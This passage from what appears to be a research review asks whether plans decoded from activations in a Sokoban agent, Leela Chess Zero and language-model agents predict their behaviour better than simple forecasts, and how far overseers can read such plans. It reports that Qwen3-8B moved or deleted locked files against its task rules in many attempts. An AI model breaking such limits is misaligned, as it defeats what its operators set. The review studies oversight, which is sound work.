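Some of the failed edits were meant to make the agent take a foolish move. The agent tends not to push a box against a wall if the box would have to come off the wall again to reach its target. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added the best-case measure. They tried all three alternatives to the direction the agent would have chosen and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

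This is a fair way to excuse impossible requests, but three attempts also succeed more often than one. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in 1 − 0.507³ ≈ 87% of positions. The reported figure for boxes is 82.5%. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 20%, and the reported figure is 21%. Extra attempts alone would produce about the same jump from the average to the best case, so the jump doesn't mean that the edits became more precise.

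A weak effect can also come from an edit that leaves most of the plan in place. The researchers changed the activations only at the current square of the box, target or agent, so the other squares still encoded the old route. They suspect that this contradiction makes the network malfunction. The agent also replans after edits stop. On a nearly empty level, it followed an edited box route for four steps while the researchers kept editing, then found a shorter route as soon as they stopped. Agent directions may also matter only in certain situations. On a custom level with two equally good paths, edits with the agent probe reliably determined which one the agent took.

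*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same network by members of the same team, provides better evidence that the edits were at fault. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classified 59 as "path channels", which are active along the future routes of boxes or of the agent. Anyone who knows these labels can read the plan from the channels without a probe.

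Editing the agent-movement channels directly redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the agent probe. For boxes, the improvement was small, from 82.5% to 86.3%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes the difference to how probes learn. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan. Using those channels doesn't make the forecast worse, but part of any edit made with the probe is wasted on them. The 7.1% therefore understates how much the agent uses its own planned path. Even 53.2% is probably an underestimate, since the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't restrict the test to those moments.

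Edits to two small groups of channels that hold the agent's next action controlled the agent 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. But these channels forecast only that action, which leaves an overseer hardly any time to react.

### How far ahead the path channels reach

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This division helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The short-term channel holds the first push and the long-term channel holds the second, which moves into the short-term channel once the first push is done. The box probe was trained on labels that record only the next box to leave each square, so it was not trained to read the second push, even though the network represents it.

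The study measures these forecasts by AUC, which is the chance that a channel is more active on a square where the predicted move happens than on one where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC is less impressive when the move is rare. If the move happens on one of 100 squares and the AUC is 0.95, about five of the other 99 squares will, on average, be more active than the right one.

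In an appendix, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from five features of the board, such as where the boxes and empty targets are. The correlation with the real activations was below 20% for every channel. When they added the future moves, the correlation averaged about 66% for the box-movement channels. This is good evidence that the channels contain more than a copy of the board. But a behavioural baseline has to predict moves from the board, not activations, and a linear model of a few local features would be a weak baseline anyway.

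In another experiment, the researchers erased at every step what the path channels had stored on the previous step, and let the network recompute them from the board and the remaining channels. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%. The agent evidently depends on planning it did on earlier steps. A forecaster that sees only the current board has to redo that planning and may arrive at a different plan.

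The channels also suggest where a decoded plan would differ from a sensible guess. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. So it seems to favour whichever route it can complete first. That is normally the shorter route, so an observer who assumes the agent takes the shortest route will usually be right. Levels where the network completes a longer route first would make good counterfactual test positions.

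### When the plan improves and the board stands still

Taufeeque and colleagues also made their agent wait at the start of a level by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. As in Bush and colleagues' experiment, the decoded plan grew longer and matched later behaviour better. Six of these thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, but the share declined slightly with more than 16.

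That small net gain hides many changes in behaviour:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.3% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.2% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.5% |

Together, the first four rows imply that the agent played differently in at least a third of the levels, although both runs started from the same board. A forecast from the starting board alone can't be right about both runs. In one of the paper's examples, the agent without thinking time pushes one box aside and then blocks another while moving a third, which makes the level unsolvable. With thinking time, it moves the third box first and solves the level.

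Pacing gives the agent similar extra time during normal play. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way for the agent to get enough computation on harder levels. The decoded plan is unusually poor when pacing begins, with an F1 of 51, and then improves by about 1.0 points per step, compared with 0.6 at matched steps without pacing. Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early loops, which suggests that most of them were a way to gain thinking time.

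An observer can see each loop in the agent's past moves, but a probe trained to detect pacing from the activations reached an F1 of only 31, compared with 13 for always answering "pacing". The details of the loop may not matter much. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced loops with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. A board-only forecaster might therefore improve a good deal if it also received the number of steps since the level began.

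## A chess network tested on positions with hidden best moves

The DRC's memory complicates any comparison with a forecaster who sees only the current board, because the network has also received earlier inputs. A chess network allows a simpler comparison. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), the first study of look-ahead inside Leela, examined the policy network without the search. This network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. Jenner and colleagues also retrained it slightly to ignore earlier positions, so anyone who sees the board has the network's complete input.

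The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. Even without search, it plays far better than most amateurs.

### Puzzles that a small network fails

Many good chess moves are obvious from the board, such as taking an undefended queen, so a probe that predicts them proves little. Jenner and colleagues therefore began with about 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

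They filtered the puzzles with a second network that has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gives each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

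About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained after filtering. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%.

### The probe and its only control

The probe predicts the square where the player's follow-up move will land. It receives Leela's activations for the puzzle's starting position and the square where the first move lands, which is given by Leela's output. It scores every square by combining the activations there with those at the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues trained it on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 92%, using activations from after layer 12.

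The only control was the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. It scored 15%, 77 points below the probe on the trained network, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what Leela learned in training. But the gap doesn't show how well someone could predict the follow-up from the board, because a random network is a poor basis for prediction.

### What behavioural forecasts would score

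At least three predictors could serve as a behavioural baseline: a weaker engine, a network trained to imitate Leela, and Leela itself played forward. Jenner and colleagues didn't measure how well any of them predicts Leela's moves, but the way they filtered positions largely determines how two of them would score.

| Forecast of the follow-up move | Accuracy on the filtered puzzles |
|---|---|
| Probe on Leela's activations | 92% (measured) |
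| Probe on a random copy of Leela | 15% (measured) |
| Small network used for the filter | Close to 0%, because of the filter |
| Network trained on the board and Leela's first move | Unknown |
| Leela played forward | 100%, because of the filter |

The small network does badly because the researchers removed the puzzles on which it did well. Beating it here would be no achievement. (Two later studies describe the filter as testing it only on the first move, in which case it might predict some follow-ups.)

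Playing Leela forward means letting it choose the first move, adding the opponent's reply, and letting it choose again. In every remaining puzzle, Leela's top choices match the best line and the small network's top choice is the right reply, so this simulation can't fail on these puzzles. It requires only two more network runs. A strong chess engine that had never seen Leela play would also score close to 100%, since Leela plays the best moves in all of them. Opponents in real games are less predictable, which would make both the simulation and the probe less accurate.

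The evidence lacks a comparison with a network trained on the same puzzles to predict the follow-up from the board. That network should also receive Leela's first move, because the probe does. Once a forecaster knows that the knight goes to g6, the rook's checkmate is much easier to find. The network could also learn that these puzzles usually begin with a sacrifice. Its score would show how much of the 92% requires Leela's activations.

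### Activation patching

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to test whether Leela's choice of first move depends on information about the follow-up. The method compares a puzzle with an altered version of it, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original board and on the altered one, recording the activations.
2. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
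3. Measure how much less the network now favours the correct first move.

The alteration adds or removes a pawn, or moves another piece. From a few hundred candidates per puzzle, the researchers picked one that made Leela stop choosing the correct move but hardly affected the small network. This focuses the test on whatever Leela computes that the small network doesn't.

They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the follow-up's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the altered square and the first move's landing square. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

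In many puzzles, a single attention head in layer 12 carries some of the information that passes from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Blocking the head's connection between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking its other 4,095 connections together.

This is good evidence that information stored at the follow-up's square affects Leela's first move. However, patching mostly removes support for the right move, without making Leela follow another line. In the Sokoban edits, by contrast, Bush and colleagues wrote a new route into the agent's memory and the agent then took it.

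### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes both players' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on a random network.

Some of that fall may come from the labels. To be included, a seven-move puzzle only needed Leela to favour the first three moves of its solution, not the later ones. The probe's label for the seventh move is the best move, which Leela might not play. A low score could therefore mean that Leela hasn't computed that far ahead or that it would play a different move.

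The results also depend heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the line ends in checkmate. In other positions, a different head matters more, or no single head matters much more than the rest. The fifth move's square had a strong effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others. A plan reader that does well on sacrifices may therefore do badly on other positions, and an average over all puzzles could hide large differences.

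Cruz then looked for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. About 600 of roughly 4 million puzzles met this and further conditions. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The network apparently represents both continuations and compares them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela.

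As with the arrows in Sokoban, a probe could decode both lines correctly without revealing which one the network will follow. Positions like these would be a good test of whether a probe can predict that choice, but Cruz didn't score any forecasts on them. Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, though a forecaster can use either if it predicts what the network does.

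### Puzzles solved and then lost

A decoded line correctly forecasts a network's play only if the network goes on to play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the chess network Leela does not play the decoded line. They used the logit lens, which leaves out everything the layers after a chosen layer would add and passes the result to the network's output stage. This gives the move Leela would choose if its computation ended at the chosen layer.

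In one puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate, and every other move leaves the player losing badly. The capture has a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13, and 6% in the final output, where Leela gives a higher probability to a quiet queen move to c8.

The researchers call such cases forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 hard puzzles that Leela solves, using nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to favour the rest of the solution once the first move was played for it.

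The network still seems to look ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up's square had a similar but somewhat smaller effect, and a probe predicted that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Random networks also gave lower scores on the forgotten puzzles, so some of the drop may come from the positions themselves.

But Sandmann and colleagues had to give the probe the correct first move, because Leela chooses a different one. The probe was 79% accurate at decoding a line that Leela never plays. Predicting Leela's next move from that line would give the wrong answer in all 8,648 puzzles.

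It is less certain that look-ahead produced all the lost solutions. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Blocking the layer-12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while blocking all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%. Also blocking a similar connection in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because information can take other paths, but Leela may have found some of the solutions in a simpler way.

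### Why Leela drops the winning move

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads just before the final step of the last layer.

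To test the explanation, the researchers edited the activations at layer 13 to make Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Edits in random directions helped much less.

In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the edit also let Leela solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer. The edit therefore seems to make Leela play more aggressively in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often aggressive. Safe play is probably a major cause of the forgotten puzzles, but it may explain fewer than 71.7% of them.

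### A harsh test for a forecast from the plan

The forgotten puzzles are counterfactual test positions, because the decoded line usually calls for a sacrifice while Leela's habits favour a quiet move.

However, the researchers sorted the puzzles by what Leela finally played, so a forecast that it will play the solution's first move must score 0% on the forgotten puzzles and 100% on the solved ones. The forecast's accuracy across both sets is more useful: it is right on 23,601 of 32,249 puzzles, or 73%. In about a quarter of these hard puzzles, Leela finds the solution at some point in its computation but plays a different move.

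Always predicting the cautious move would do worse. The published percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 ordinary puzzles are forgotten. Sacrifices occur in 57% of those and in 26% of the solved puzzles. So when a puzzle involves a sacrifice and Leela finds the solution at some layer, it drops that solution only about one time in ten. A behavioural forecaster would have to learn which sacrifices Leela avoids.

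A better plan reader would also have to predict when Leela's preference for safe moves will determine what it plays, and the activations may help. Leela has a second output that estimates its chance of winning. Before the first move, this estimate averages 21.6% on forgotten puzzles and 63.0% on solved ones. A probe trained on the moves Leela actually plays could use such signals to make the prediction. The probes in these studies were trained on the correct solutions instead, so their training didn't teach them to predict Leela's mistakes.

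The forecast also depends on which version of Leela someone wants to predict. In normal use, the program searches through continuations before it moves. Sandmann and colleagues measured how often it then plays the correct first move on the forgotten puzzles:

| Search budget (positions) | Plays the solution's first move |
|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 0.0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
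| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Search helps because the network's evaluation usually shows the win much more clearly after the sacrifice has been played. The same decoded solution therefore predicts the full program's move almost perfectly but is useless for predicting the network's move without search. Similarly, a plan decoded from a language model might fail to predict what the whole system does when the model acts through additional software.

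### How much of chess the hard puzzles cover

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their results come from 2.5% of a puzzle collection, and puzzles are already unusual moments in a game. Most of the effects were also weaker when the reply landed on a different square from the first move, which happened in 53% of the original puzzles but only 17% of the filtered ones. The averages therefore probably overstate how much look-ahead contributes in ordinary tactical positions.

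The filter is still a sensible way to find test positions. Suppose a plan reader correctly predicts 92% of follow-ups in the hard puzzles, a board-only forecaster predicts 50%, and the two tie everywhere else. Because the hard puzzles make up only 2.5% of the collection, the plan reader's overall lead would be about one percentage point. That average would hide a large advantage in the positions where the board misleads people, which may be the ones an overseer cares about most. Reporting the gain on the hard positions along with their share of all positions would show both how large the advantage is and how often it applies.

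The 2.5% doesn't measure how often the plan would help. The filter drops a puzzle whenever the small network gives one of the player's moves more than 10% probability, even if the network would have played a different move. The network would therefore have got some of the discarded puzzles wrong too. But a stronger board-only forecaster would solve many of the puzzles that remain.

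## Language-model agents: decoded moves, beliefs and values

A language-model agent usually writes out some reasoning before it names an action. Researchers can therefore read its activations either right after it reads the prompt or after it finishes reasoning but before it acts. The later reading is closer to the action, so it should predict the action better, but it leaves less time to intervene.

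*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, compares decoded plans with observable behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model has to reach a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, which range from having no inner walls to being full mazes. At each step, the prompt shows the whole current grid as text but no earlier moves. The model reasons briefly, then moves up, down, left or right.

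The researchers recorded activations at three tokens (units of text) just before the reasoning and at three just after it. From each set, they trained small transformers to output the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that the decoder couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. The decoder with two layers did best overall:

| First N moves all correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance (0.25^N) |
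|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| N = 5 | 7.3% | lower | 0.098% |
| N = 6 | 5.0% | lower | 0.024% |
| N = 7 | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

The activations after reasoning give better forecasts for up to four moves, and those before reasoning give better ones from five moves on. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the whole route to the next move.

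The decoder's 66.5% score probably understates how settled the agent's next move is. According to the same paper, the model gives its chosen action a probability close to 1 once it has reasoned. The decoder's errors therefore come more from its own limits, or those of the three tokens it received, than from uncertainty in the agent's choice.

Longer forecasts have a different problem. After every move, the agent gets a new prompt and reasons from scratch, with some randomness in its wording. Nothing carries over except its new position, so a five-move forecast can succeed only if the agent arrives at the same route each time. The DRC, by contrast, keeps its plan in memory from one move to the next.

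### Ten shortest paths

Chance is the only baseline for these forecasts, and it is a very weak one. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and two up, with no walls. By chance, a guess at five moves is right about 0.1% of the time. But every shortest path consists of three moves right and two up in some order, and there are only ten such orders:

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

If the agent is equally likely to take any of these ten paths, guessing one at random is correct 10% of the time. That is about a hundred times better than chance and requires knowing only the goal's position. For the first move alone, guessing "right" is correct 60% of the time, because six of the ten paths start that way.

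The 10% is only an illustration and can't be compared directly with the decoder's 7.3%, because most of the grids in the experiment have walls and the agent doesn't always take a shortest path.

The paper's behavioural results allow a rough estimate of how well a shortest-path program would predict the agent's moves on real grids. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the agent's moves were optimal. A program that names one best move would therefore be right about 87% of the time if there were never a tie, and about 43% of the time if two moves were always equally good and the agent chose evenly between them. The decoders that read the activations before reasoning scored 41.5% with two layers and 45.5% with one, near the bottom of that range.

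In the full mazes there is only one route to the goal, so ties can't occur. The agent made the optimal move 66.6% of the time there, and the program would predict exactly those moves correctly. If the agent's errors were independent, the program would get five moves in a row right in 0.666⁵ ≈ 13% of cases. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because they average over whole episodes, while the decoder predicts from the start, where the agent is furthest from the goal and tends to make more mistakes. Still, a program that uses no information about the model except its goal might well match the decoder.

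### A blurred copy of the grid

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations by predicting whether each square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The probes were right for about 75% of squares before reasoning and 60% after. The decoded map usually places the agent and the goal near their true positions, but it often marks several neighbouring squares as well, and it misses many walls.

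The prompt contains the whole grid, so a forecaster can locate the walls without a probe. The decoded map could still improve forecasts if it showed how the agent misreads the grid, because a forecaster could then predict the agent's mistakes.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. A forecaster who assumes that the agent moves optimally would therefore predict better by planning on the real grid. The evidence for the decoded map is that 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. However, if one or two of the four possible moves are optimal at each step, 25% to 50% of random moves would be optimal too. A forecaster also doesn't know in advance which moves will be mistakes.

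Attempts to change the agent's moves by editing its activations are hard to interpret. On 7×7 grids, the researchers moved either the agent or the goal, then copied activations from the altered run into the original. Copying one layer at a time changed none of 456 actions. Copying all layers at once always changed the action, but copying them at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. None of these edits targeted the decoded sequence of moves, so its causal effect remains untested.

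### Activations against a word count

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) compares probes with forecasts from the visible text, although its probes decode the state of the environment and not the agent's plans. The agents manage four files, each locked or unlocked, and must archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first message gives the lock status of every file. After that, a background process occasionally flips the lock on a file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. To know the current state, the agent has to combine these announcements with what it read earlier.

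The probes read activations of the model Qwen3-8B at the end of the prompt, before it reasons about its next command. Their rivals used the same text that the model had received:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.79 |
| Classifier on weighted word counts | 0.77 |
| Last lock value written for the file | 0.76 |
| Replay of every event in order | 1.00 |

Balanced accuracy gives "locked" and "unlocked" equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the word-count classifier, but the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 3.7, so the probe may not be better. A short program that replays the events gets every lock's state right.

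The probes, too, did poorly on cases that require some computation. Mouseli and Moayedi refitted them and separated files whose last written value was still correct from files whose lock had since flipped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new probes averaged about 0.9 on the correct values but only 0.54 to 0.61 on the outdated ones, so they seem mostly to have recovered values stated explicitly in the text.

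Even perfectly decoding which files are locked wouldn't be enough to predict what the agent will do. With reasoning turned off and an accurate table of all the locks placed right before the command, Qwen3-8B still targeted a locked file in 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with 6% after its own reasoning.

The written reasoning had a much stronger effect on the action. The researchers built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, the agent moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in 43 when it was locked. A forecast based on whether the file was actually locked would have missed nearly all of those 43 violations.

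### Knowing where the wall is and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines decoded states with an estimate of the agent's preferences. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. Before the model reasoned, probes on its activations were always right about whether it held the key and whether the door was open, and they placed it within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. After it reasoned, all three readings were less accurate, and the figure for position fell to 60.8%.

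To model the agent's preferences, the researchers fitted a value model, which gives each state a value based on the activations recorded there and predicts that the agent will favour moves leading to higher-valued states. They fitted its weights to the agent's own moves, then tested it on states left out of the fitting. The model predicted 45.2% of the agent's moves when the agent reasoned first, and 29.2% when they forced the agent to answer without reasoning.

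The 25% accuracy expected from random guessing among four moves is again too low a baseline. When it acted without reasoning, the agent chose some moves much more often than others, so always predicting its most common move might be at least 29.2% accurate.

The belief-action gap in the title measures how much value the agent gives up by its choice:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

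The expectation is an average over the agent's possible positions, according to the probe. In the paper's illustration, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent moves right, which has 2.47, a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 real decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes' estimates of the agent's position had become less certain. I wouldn't read too much into that fall, because a value model that mispredicts more than half of the agent's moves will produce gaps even when the agent follows its own preferences, and the model for moves after reasoning was more accurate.

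A control on a four-room grid gives clearer evidence. A value model trained on the agent's own moves reached 45.4% accuracy. When the researchers replaced those labels with the moves of a shortest-path algorithm, keeping the activations and training procedure the same, accuracy rose to 96.0%. A good player's moves were therefore much easier to learn from the activations than the agent's own.

Some of that difference comes from randomness, because the agent can act differently each time it visits a state, while the algorithm's labels stay the same. The value model also averages the activations over all visits to a state, which removes details specific to each decision. A probe on the activations from a single decision might predict the agent's actions with more than 45% accuracy.

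Okcu and colleagues got a much better forecast by stopping the model partway through its reasoning, making it choose a move at once, and recording the probability it gave each option. The move it eventually made received an average probability of 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the final quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. This method amounts to a simulated run of the agent, and any probe that reads the agent's intentions during its reasoning should have to predict its moves more accurately than this method does.

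The researchers also asked the model questions about its surroundings as it reasoned, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall after correctly answering that the way was blocked. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions they examined, and at least one of its six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

These answers did slightly improve one forecast, which was whether the model would go from preferring an optimal move to preferring a worse one within the next three sentences. The score measures how well a forecaster ranks the cases where this happens above the others, and random ranking gets 0.066. A reasonable behavioural baseline scored 0.273, using the model's progress through its reasoning, its confidence in the current move and how much its preferences had just shifted. Adding the answers raised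 the score to 0.334, with a 95% interval for the gain from 0.014 to 0.123. The answers came from asking the model questions, which doesn't require access to its activations.

As in the file-lock experiments, editing the text had more effect than editing the activations. Inserting a sentence that called the model's second choice correct made it switch to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move less than 70% probability, and in 62.5% of cases where it had given it 95% or more. Adding to the activations a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning succeeded in 20.8% of cases.

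### Better moves that the agent doesn't make

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents act against a value that a probe can decode. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on two tasks. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5×5 map and discovers obstacles only when it is next to them. The value of a move depends on how far from the goal it leaves the agent, given the obstacles seen so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent looks for a product that matches an instruction. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging its final rewards.

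They trained linear probes to pick the better action from the activations before the model answers. Then they compared the probe's pick with the agent's top choice. "Right" in the table means the action with the higher value:

| Task and model | Both right | Probe right, agent wrong | Both wrong | Most often they can agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 0.3% | 39.9% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.2% | 62.4% |
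| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% | 65.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 7.4% | 47.8% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 10.3% | 50.7% |

The last column follows from the others. The probe's pick can correctly forecast the agent's action only when both choose the best action or both miss it, and even then their picks may differ. In Grid, the probe picks the best move between 97.9% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model, yet its pick matches the 7B model's move in at most 40% of cases. A more accurate probe would hardly improve the forecast, because the agent so often makes a move other than the best one.

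In WebShop, the agent followed the probe's pick close to 50% of the time, which makes the pick almost useless for predicting which of two products the agent will choose. Even an agent that went against the probe 90% of the time would be as predictable as one that followed it 90% of the time, because a forecaster could reverse the prediction. To make better predictions from these probes, a forecaster would have to learn *when* the agent follows the decoded value. The probes couldn't learn this from their training labels, which marked the better action rather than the one the agent took. Similarly, the chess probes learned winning lines that Leela sometimes abandons.

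The decoded value appears to have some connection to behaviour. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. But Luo and colleagues then measured how activations change when the values change, for instance when one cell on the map goes from free to blocked, and used those differences as edits. In the later layers, these edits shifted the models' preferences towards the probe's favoured action more consistently than random edits of the same size did.

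When applied throughout an episode, the edits raised the 7B model's success in Grid from 14 to 30 of 100 maps and the 32B model's average reward in WebShop from 0.358 to 0.452. The other gains were smaller. For example, GPT-OSS-20B went from succeeding on 58 maps to 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published comparison of outcomes also has no runs with random edits, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the direction of the edits.

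### When a record of past behaviour would do better

Agents that ignore a good option often repeat the same actions instead, and repetition is easy to predict from behaviour. In Grid, 81.2% of the 7B model's episodes contained at least one loop in which it alternated between two actions, such as left and right, compared with 41.6% for the 32B model and 32.5% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The Grid prompt lists the agent's position, the goal and the cells seen so far, but no past moves. An agent that returns to a square without discovering anything new therefore gets the same prompt again. If it always takes its most probable action, it will make the same move as before and stay in the loop until time runs out. A forecaster that looks up what the agent did last time it was on that square would be right at every step of the loop, while the value probe would keep predicting the move that gets the agent out.

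In the key-and-door grid, an overseer could also record which move the agent makes most often in each state and predict that move. The grid has only 142 possible states, and Okcu and colleagues collected 3,194 decisions on it, an average of at least 22 per state. This method wouldn't work for states the agent has never visited, which is where the researchers tested their value model, but an agent that does the same job every day will mostly be in familiar situations.

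Some habits also carry over to new situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passes a useless key. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 67.3% of these episodes. In other grids with a useless key, 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. A shortest-path program gives no basis for predicting either pattern, but anyone who had watched the agent for a while could predict them. Showing that decoded plans add predictive information would require a probe to outperform a forecaster that has learned these habits, ideally on grids where the agent breaks them.

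## Text not yet written: hidden states against readers of the same text

A language model writing a story works only from text, so a forecaster can read everything the model has read. Jung and colleagues used this to test decodability, predictive advantage and causal effect in one study.

Four open-weight models (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, with 24 to 32 billion parameters) wrote stories in response to the same instruction, "Write a long story", and 500 from each were kept. Another language model then marked the main events in every finished story, 23,355 in total (about 12 per story), and gave each event one or more of three labels. An internal event changes what a character thinks, feels or wants, a social event changes a relationship between characters, and a world-state event changes something in the world around them. Three people checked the events in 30 of OLMo's stories, and 92%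 of those events were accepted by at least two of the three.

The labels don't depend on the plot, so a probe trained on one story can make forecasts about another. The horizon is measured in events, and one event ahead means the next event that hasn't started yet. Events are on average 344 characters (roughly 60 words) apart, so even a forecast one event ahead usually reaches well past the next few words.

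At the end of each event, a linear probe uses one layer's activations to estimate how likely each label is for a later event. The researchers trained the probes on 300 stories per model, used another 100 to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 100.

The text-only predictors get the same story, cut off at exactly the same point. They use an embedding model, which represents a passage's content as a list of numbers (here 3,072). One of the two main predictors gets an embedding of the whole story so far. The other gets the average of separate embeddings, one for each stretch of text up to the end of an event. Only the instruction is left out, and it can't help because it is the same for every story.

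### A lead for the next event

Jung and colleagues score forecasts by average precision, which measures how well a forecaster ranks the cases where a label applies above the others. Suppose the next event is social at two of five test points, and the probe ranks those two first and third. The share of social points is 1/1 in the top one and 2/3 in the top three, so the average precision is the mean of those shares, 0.83. A forecaster that gives every point the same probability scores the label's frequency, which is 0.4 in this example.

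These are the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels:

| Forecast from | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| Whole text so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average over stretches of text | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
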